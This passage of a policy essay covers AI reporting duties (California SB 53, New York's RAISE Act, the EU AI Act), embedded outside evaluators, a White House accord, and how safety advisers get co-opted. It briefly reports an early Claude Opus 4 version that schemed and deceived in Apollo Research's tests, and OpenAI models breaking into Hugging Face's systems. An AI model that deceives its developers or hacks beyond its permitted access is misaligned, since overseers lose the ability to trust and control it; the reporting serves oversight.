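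In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part voted to overturn that decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" on what an impact statement covers and how detailed it is. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells, especially if it does not regulate them. A court need not cancel an approval over a flawed statement unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision. The other three justices agreed on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully reject a railway because of the oil it would carry, so studying the oil's effects would have served no purpose.

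Kavanaugh argued against strict review. He wrote that aggressive judges had led agencies that feared lawsuits to spend ever longer on their statements, and that opponents had used NEPA against solar and wind farms as well as oil. More than three years after the railway was approved, construction had not begun. On this view, the outside critics who gave Taylor's analysts their influence had become too influential themselves. Officials who no longer expect a lawsuit over every omission might also write shorter and franker statements.

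The size of the problem is unclear. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), a Columbia Law School commentary on the ruling, cites research showing that opponents took only about one in 450 NEPA decisions to court between 2001 and 2013. Agencies won most of those cases. But the courts could still have influenced much of the agencies' ordinary work, since officials may have written careful statements to avoid lawsuits.

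The commentary also reads the ruling narrowly. Judges can still intervene if an agency misses something major. The railway board had unusually little power over the oil, whereas an agency that leases public land for drilling has more reason to study a lease's effects on the climate, because it can refuse the lease over them.

Lower courts have mostly read the ruling broadly. According to ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, the appeals court in Washington that had cancelled the railway's approval wrote in a gas pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be. Other appeals courts applied the ruling to the shorter assessments that agencies write for smaller projects. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 appeals decisions in the rest of 2025, of which the agencies won 12. They had also won every appeal decided in 2026 by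 the time Danko (2026) reviewed the record for a conference.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because agencies usually won before. Cases that are never filed may matter more. Danko noted that opponents were filing few appeals. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) reported that by November 2025 environmental groups had become more cautious about suing and conceded that they could no longer win by arguing that a review must cover broad downstream climate effects.

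The White House also revoked the Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations in early 2025 and made the revocation final in January 2026, according to *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026). Those regulations had required agencies to publish draft environmental impact statements for comment. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some let officials decide whether to publish drafts. Outsiders may therefore learn less about a project, and they also have less power to influence it.

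In *What's Left of NEPA?*, published in October, environmental law professor Farber (2026) judged that the past three years had dramatically weakened the law, and found it remarkable that people seeking faster permits still made weakening it further a top priority. A Senate permitting bill would send more challenges straight to the appeals courts, according to Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push*.

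Most of this leaves the inside half of Taylor's arrangement in place. The highway agency still has to employ someone who understands the marsh, and she still has to write down what the road will do to it. But if the director asks about leaving the oil terminal that the road will serve out of the statement, she can no longer warn that a judge will probably send it back. She can point to laws that set real limits, such as the Clean Water Act, if the project comes close to breaking one. Otherwise the statement will cover the terminal only if the director wants to know about it or fears someone other than a judge.

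## Reporting duties on AI developers

Much like the highway agency with its marsh, a company that publishes a risk report on an AI model has to describe the danger, and in most places it may then go ahead. But its safety staff get less help from outsiders than Taylor's analysts did in the 1970s. Few members of the public can judge a claim about a model they cannot inspect, and in California and New York only officials can sue a developer for reporting badly.

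### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden created the first American duty of this kind in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their plans, their protection against theft, and what their own testers had found when attacking the model.

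In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The public had no right to read the reports, so few people outside the government could say what the country had lost. Safety staff at the companies no longer had a legal reason to demand test results for the government.

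### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Biden's executive order on AI used the same 10²⁶ threshold. Most of the bill's duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with computing power below the threshold would not have to report on it, so the state's technology department must advise each year on whether the definitions need updating.

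A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped control. The framework also has to cover the company's use of outside assessors and the chance that a model it uses internally will evade oversight.

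The company decides what to write and then has to comply with it. This approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which experts advising the governor recommended that the state "trust but verify". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Making a company's safety framework legally binding helps safety staff. If the framework promises an outside test before release, a manager who wants to skip the test is proposing to break the law. But it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague or to put them in documents the law doesn't cover. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The voluntary policy contained the pledge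 to pause, which Anthropic removed two months later.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows why the deadline matters. The company published the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. A developer might still avoid the deadline by calling an early release a test, because SB 53 does not count access as a release if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

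A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing to the office. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

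The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. State officials may pass incident reports to the governor and legislators, but CalMatters (2025) noted that even those copies may have what the companies call trade secrets blacked out. Developers may also redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

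Only the attorney general can sue over these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to face that penalty, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

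| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who reads the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| Regular risk reports to officials | Summaries on internal use, every three months | Summaries on internal use, every three months | Under the code of practice, a report on each model by its release |
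| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is a little stricter than California's law. California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This helps safety researchers, because their colleagues cannot delay the report until they agree on what went wrong. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the office's consent.

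New York's new office can write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The office hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It began registering developers in November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

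An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. The auditor identifies any serious departure from the law's requirements. According to Cooley (2026), the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit, and to send the report to a state agency and the attorney general.

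New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Without an auditor, a safety researcher who thinks her company has broken its framework has to persuade the company itself or take the riskier step of going to the state.

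The European threshold is one-tenth of the American one. A general-purpose model above it counts as carrying "systemic risk" unless its maker shows otherwise. The company must tell the Commission about the model, test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allowed the Commission to fine companies from August 2026.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report that justifies the decision to release it. It normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators. European officials can therefore read a company's full argument that a model's risks are acceptable, while Californian officials receive summaries.

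### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 against what he called the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws and told officials to consider suing the states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act three months later. By early December 2026, Congress had not replaced the state laws.

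Members of Congress have tried to write a national rule. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of an unsafe model. Safety advocates might give up several reporting duties for that power, if the government were willing to use it.

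Neither draft had become law by December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November elections, though a federal standard has become more likely. California and New York both allow their officials to accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, but Davis Polk found that no such rule existed when New York finished its law. More states may join California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

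### One report, from evaluation to sign-off

Besides their safety frameworks, companies produce two main kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A system card is a long model card that also describes a new model's known faults. In a risk report, a company argues that the danger from its models as a whole is acceptable.

Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, show how a finding passes from one stage to the next. The company's framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic asked volunteers to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model met the framework's threshold, though the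 result did not prove that it did.

Safety staff have the most influence at this stage, because they design the test and can say beforehand what score would count. Anthropic's framework also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted a normal release. The same score would have changed nothing if the framework had required proof of danger instead.

Anthropic also gave an early version of the model to Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, whose testers found that the model schemed and deceived so often that they advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic printed this advice in the system card. It replied that the early version had been too ready to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely corrected the fault. Once a finding like this is in the draft system card, the people writing it have to respond, and a researcher can reasonably ask for a new test to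 show that the correction worked.

Dario Amodei and an executive called the responsible scaling officer made the final decision. They released the model with the stronger safeguards, which included tighter protection against theft and classifiers to block dangerous questions about weapons.

A researcher who still disagrees at this point can refuse to put her name to the document. SB 53 does not require any particular person to certify a report, so the company can find another author unless its own procedure calls for her approval. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company makes reasonably and in good faith. If she has told her managers in writing that a sentence is misleading, the company will find it much harder to use that exception. She may also have legal protection if she reports the matter to the attorney general.

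Anthropic later tried making disagreement a regular part of its risk reporting. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. A separate internal team reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument, and Anthropic published their reviews. Such a review cannot stop a release, but it lets staff put an objection on record without first having to persuade their colleagues.

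### Outside readers with inside access

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff inside the company had access much like that of its own employees. Amodei had promised something similar on 12 September, about five weeks earlier. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

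Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR's staff are there at the company's invitation and cannot make it do anything. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and they work for a government that can order it to change its conduct.

They can still help its safety staff. Suppose a researcher thinks that a draft report makes a bad test result sound better than it was. An outside reader would never see the original result, but an embedded assessor may be able to look it up, and the people drafting the report know this. The researcher could also tell the assessor that the test deserves attention. Her managers might then correct the wording before METR publishes anything, much as Taylor's engineers sometimes listened to biologists because a conservation group was likely to sue.

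OpenAI announced a wider but looser arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

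Delays can do a lot of harm when models replace one another within months. If an assessor finds a fault before a launch and publishes it three months after the launch, the finding can improve the next model, but customers have already been using the faulty one. Assessors are also limited to agreed areas of work, so one with permission to study one danger may never see evidence of another. On the other hand, OpenAI would find it difficult to dismiss a conclusion that four organisations had reached separately. METR, which works at both companies, can also notice when one takes a precaution that the other says is impractical.

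Embedded assessors face the same risk of capture that Schlanger saw in civil-rights offices, though having separate employers gives them some protection. Both arrangements were only weeks old in early December, so it was too early to know whether either would change a release.

### A rulebook that only the companies have read

The White House set up almost the opposite arrangement, with government evaluators and no public reports. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a process for reviewing the most capable models. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer can work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partners receive it. The order protects the companies'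 secrets, and under its terms the process is not a compulsory licence.

On 4 August officials reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and told them it would stay private. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling". According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms outside the meeting would not join a process they knew so little about.

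People with otherwise very different views objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for AI, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents, a second Fortune article (2026) reported two days later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime".

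The White House did not explain its reasons, though it may have had good ones. The process deals largely with hacking, and a published list of tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, or help developers train a model to pass them without making it safer.

But secrecy makes a reporting duty far less useful to a minority adviser. A safety researcher at a participating company still gets an early deadline and an expert reader, which may be enough to persuade colleagues to finish their tests sooner. Her counterpart at a company that officials did not brief has no rule to cite. McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms also fail, because outsiders cannot complain that a company has broken a rule they have never seen. If the evaluators find something alarming, the public will learn of it only if the government or the company chooses to disclose it.

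Companies may also hesitate to treat the process as voluntary. In the same month as Trump's order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Safety staff could use the fear of another such order to get precautions that the framework does not require. But companies then learn to satisfy particular officials, who can change their minds.

### Decisions that followed a report

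In one documented case, a test result changed how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, though it had no firm evidence that the agent had reached that level. Each company's own framework had already set out how to respond to the possible danger. No American law then required either company to report, but both published their decisions, which gave outsiders a record to compare with later releases.

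The first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law did not cover the event, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The only other kind requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in at another company can therefore fall outside all of them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

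California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to find out by other means, opening a formal investigation in August and serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI paused training that August because of the accident and the publicity around it, not because a reporting duty forced it to.

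The published frameworks have been more useful to outside critics. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. The group argued that this may have broken California's law, SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation alone does not show that OpenAI broke the law. Before SB 53, critics who caught a company neglecting its own framework could only embarrass it, but now they can also ask the attorney general to act. The company's safety staff can now warn colleagues that outsiders compare its promises with its reports.

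New York's law had created jobs before it took effect. The state now has an oversight office, and the attorney general is hiring an enforcement team. The staff of both will have a professional reason to read the reports closely. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the state could also send confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

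The quarterly summaries on internal use concern some of the most important risks, since a company may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside knows that it exists. But the summaries are confidential, and California has not published any account of what they contain or what officials did after reading them. The public therefore cannot tell whether anyone has acted on them, for example by adding a safeguard.

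In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. They want California to get better at evaluating models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They have inside knowledge and some stake in the outcome, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

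Starting in 2027, the office must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents. The reports will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. SB 53 does not require the office to record whether any company changed, delayed or dropped a model because of what it had to report.

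## When taking part lends credibility to weak policy

A risk report is easier to believe if respected safety researchers helped write it. Their involvement is useful when the report is sound, but if a company or government has settled on a weak policy, it can protect that policy from criticism that might have strengthened it.

Advisers can lend credibility to weak policy without changing their minds or saying anything untrue. A leader may give a critic a seat on a committee and hear fewer complaints from her afterwards. Colleagues may get used to an adviser's objections and feel reassured because they listened to them. Officials may mention the adviser whenever outsiders complain.

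### Seats without power

Co-optation means absorbing critics into an institution so that they threaten it less. Selznick developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his book on the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Authority's leaders let local agencies, mainly the state agricultural colleges, run its farm programme. These agencies were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby with many allies in Congress.

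The colleges and the Farm Bureau were strong enough to hurt the Authority, so its leaders gave them real influence over policy without saying so publicly. Selznick called this informal co-optation. In its early years the Authority bought a wide strip of land around its reservoirs to protect the shore and keep it open to the public. The farm interests wanted that land in private hands, and the Authority eventually switched to buying as little of it as possible.

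Selznick called the treatment of ordinary farmers formal co-optation. They joined county associations that helped to run trials of the Authority's fertiliser, and so shared the work and responsibility. The county agents, who worked for the colleges, still made most of the decisions. A farmer who officially helps to run a programme will find it awkward to complain about it.

An adviser considering a seat can ask what the institution would lose if she refused. The Farm Bureau could have turned Congress against the Tennessee Valley Authority, which no single farmer could have done. A famous AI researcher has some of the same leverage, because her refusal would make headlines. She may lose it after a few years inside, once people stop thinking of her as a critic. The people offering the seat may be sincere, as the Authority's leaders seem to have been when they spoke of local democracy.

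Leaders also invite outsiders for reasons that concern their own staff more than their critics. American federal agencies consult more than a thousand advisory committees with over 75,000 members, and the law requires each committee to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) examined the campaign donations of more than a thousand randomly chosen members over 21 years and found that the committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Donations are a rough guide to opinion, but the pattern held across four administrations.

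They also found that agencies created and convened committees more often when the president's appointees disagreed with the career civil servants. Republican appointees relied more on committees at the Environmental Protection Agency, where the staff lean liberal, and Democratic appointees did so at the Pentagon. An expert invited to join one may therefore be wanted as a counterweight to the agency's own specialists.

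Appointees can use a committee in ways that help or hurt the value an advocate cares about. Under President Clinton, appointees used a committee on women in the armed forces to get past resistance inside the Pentagon. Under President George W. Bush, appointees used a committee on childhood lead poisoning to overrule career staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Under President Obama, a committee on the detention of migrant families pressed for reform, but career staff at the immigration agency thwarted it.

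Feinstein and Hemel think such committees make government more responsive to elections and give its decisions more legitimacy. They also consider an argument that judges should defer to an agency's science when an expert committee has endorsed it. If judges accept this, a member's name can help an agency defend a rule in court even if the member thought the rule too weak.

### The "favorite dove"

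James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States slid into the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war. As the subject became more sensitive, the most senior people took over, and many experts had no say. But some doubters stayed close to the president, and their colleagues treated them kindly.

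George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department for much of the period, was the most important of the doubters. Once he began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him from time to time to make his case. Thomson assumes that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right. The others felt good because they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and they then escalated the war. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits that he himself enjoyed being his superior's "favorite dove".

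Thomson describes the domestication of dissenters, in which colleagues who know what an adviser will say can discount it before she speaks, and afterwards the decision looks more careful than it was. He allows that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared discussion groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. Depending on the version, the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the case she was arguing, knew that she did not, or did not know what she believed. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate in any of these versions. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of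 more arguments for the view they already held.

A likely reason is that someone who really disagrees takes a risk by saying so and will still disagree tomorrow, so the others have to consider whether she is right. They can treat a role-player's arguments as an exercise that ends with the meeting. The experiments gave strangers short tasks and measured ideas rather than decisions, so they cannot show that Ball would have changed Johnson's mind if he had dissented sincerely and without an official role.

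Ball meant what he said, though, and his colleagues made him something like a role-player by assigning him the part of dissenter. The version of the experiment in which the group knew the role-player was sincere suggests that sincerity does not fully protect an adviser from this effect. An AI company that asks its safety lead to "make the case against" every launch may be doing the same thing without intending to. She could decline the standing role and object only to the launches that worry her. When she objects, she can bring a new test result and ask for a written decision on it, which is harder to give than a polite hearing.

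### Staying silent to stay useful

Thomson's best-known idea is the effectiveness trap, in which officials stay silent or give way on one decision to keep their influence over later ones. That influence depends on a reputation for being sound, which colleagues can damage by whispering that "Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness". Thomson saw even senior men with wealth and a secure place in history fall into the trap. He thought it also kept officials from resigning in protest, especially in the United States, where they have no seat in a parliament to go back to.

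The reasoning has some merit, since an adviser who fights over everything will soon have no influence left. But an official can make the same argument at every decision, because a later one might always matter more, and influence he never uses does no good. Thomson's officials were not saving theirs for any particular date or issue.

The doubters' one regular job was public relations. The White House thought they were the best people to calm sceptical professors and clergy because they shared some of their doubts. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on this work. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of angry Quakers and academics, with orders to keep them away from policymakers. In 1965, Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to put a question mark after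 the title.

An institution can borrow the reputation of the people who work for it. A visitor who met a humane and well-informed official could reasonably conclude that the White House was listening, even though it had given that official a job that kept him away from the decisions. The safety staff of an AI company can have the same effect on a worried legislator, even if everything they tell her is true.

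Thomson wrote from memory about a policy he had come to think immoral, and he lists many other causes of the war, including exhaustion and wishful thinking. He cannot show that louder objections from Ball would have stopped the war. His account of how it felt to be a tolerated critic is more reliable, since he was one.

### Europe's "red lines"

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, came to believe he had helped make a weak document look respectable. In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group, eventually with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines for AI. Metzinger represented the European University Association, an association of about 850 universities, so the group could draw on the universities' reputation as well as his own.

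Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They organised several workshops on the subject, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. Metzinger writes in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that their list included autonomous weapons that kill, the scoring of citizens by governments, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. He says the group's chairman, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked him whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Many of the industry members, and others who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on removing the words "red lines" altogether.

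The published guidelines of April 2019 use the term "critical concerns" instead. According to Metzinger, three of the red lines had disappeared and the group had weakened the rest. He called the result ethics washing, meaning that companies encourage debates about ethics to delay binding rules. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, was also disappointed, but he is not an independent witness, because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

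In an extract reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He feared that the public would mistake a voluntary text for a limit on what companies could do.

The group's members had reasons to accept the compromise, since the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and a group that included many companies was unlikely to agree on a list of bans. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, was one of the few campaign groups that took part. Its policy analyst Daniel Leufer said that it had pushed for regulation and red lines and had criticised industry's dominance of the group, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The article also reports that Access Now received money from technology companies and that the Commission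 refused to release the experts' declarations of independence. In June 2019 the expert group went further, publishing policy recommendations that called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale.

Two months after the Commission published its plans for AI regulation in February 2020, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that it had not listened to its own experts. The German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, appeared under a line asking whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

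Both sides can point to the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines, and it bans some kinds of social scoring, so one of the three red lines that Metzinger named is now partly law. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons. It also does not ban AI that people cannot control, although the makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce that risk. Members who stayed and compromised can say that they prepared the way for the act. Metzinger could reply that five years is the kind of delay he accused companies of wanting. If the ethicists had walked out in 2019, the law might have come sooner or been weaker, and the record does not show which.

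### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a one-page agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It is titled "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the president's name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The agreement came two and a half months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and five weeks before the midterm elections.

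The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and to give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to have an independent external auditor check the controls and to set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

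Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and that he would soon name someone to oversee it. The accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted.

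Critics objected mostly to who would be in charge. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing when hacking incidents were likely to become more serious. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability and regulation. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor who checks a company against controls it chose may find everything in order and learn little about the danger.

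The signatories defended the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that companies need, including the freedom to make models safer. The accord's text also says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. But no federal law was close. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force were obsolete and that agreement was "elusive".

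The accord gained the most credibility from Dario Amodei's signature, because few people in the industry had called more loudly for a slowdown. He seems to have seen the danger of appearing satisfied, since he told reporters at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were "still under discussion". But a senator who is unsure about an AI bill will probably remember that Anthropic signed, and may have missed his caveats.

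It is hard to name a safeguard the accord produced. Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside evaluators that autumn, which fit the accord's promise of external audits, but Amodei and Altman had each made that commitment before the accord.

The accord could have displaced a stronger policy only if one was possible. Trump opposed new legislation and promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of AI, so the Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models had little chance of becoming law soon, with or without the accord. The accord may do more harm later, if companies tell a new Congress that they already have auditors and need no law.

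Voluntary arrangements can also become binding. The Center for American Progress argues that this has already happened to the administration's earlier process for testing models. It says that process and June's export controls on Anthropic are among several steps that together amount to a licensing regime. But officials strengthened the testing process by using a separate legal power, and the companies' promises played little part. The accord has no such power behind it.

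### A sum with made-up numbers

A simple calculation shows what an adviser has to estimate when she decides whether to help with a weak policy. Suppose the weak policy would remove 10 units of risk, and 14 with her help. A strong policy would remove 50. If she refuses to take part, the strong policy has a 20 per cent chance of replacing the weak one. The expected reduction is then

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 units.

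If she takes part, her name makes the weak policy look better and the chance of the strong one falls to some lower figure, *q*. The expected reduction is

50*q* + 14(1 − *q*) = 14 + 36*q* units.

The two are equal when *q* is 4/36, or about 11 per cent. Taking part does more harm than good only if it cuts the strong policy's chance from 20 per cent to below about 11. If her presence doesn't change that chance, taking part is better by 3.2 units.

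The answer changes a lot with the inputs. The table alters one of them at a time.

| Case | Expected reduction if she refuses | Taking part is worse if the strong policy's chance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 18 | 11 per cent |
| Her help adds 1 unit, not 4 | 18 | 18 per cent |
| Her help adds 8 units | 18 | Never worse |
| The strong policy removes 100 units | 28 | 16 per cent |
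| The strong policy had only a 5 per cent chance | 12 | Never worse |

An adviser who only improves the wording of a weak policy should therefore worry about even a small loss of support for a strong one. If the strong policy was never likely to pass, she can help with the weak one at little risk. On these numbers, a company that signed the September accord could defend itself by saying that Congress was not going to act, and a critic would have to show that the chance of action was higher than the company claimed.

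Nobody can measure most of these inputs. She will either take part or stay out, so nobody can observe the strong policy's prospects in both cases. Counting votes may give a rough figure for a bill about to reach the floor, but not for a law nobody has drafted. Nor does anyone know how much risk a strong AI policy would remove, since no government has tried one for long enough to find out. She can estimate her own contribution by comparing drafts from before and after her advice, though officials might have made some of the changes without her.

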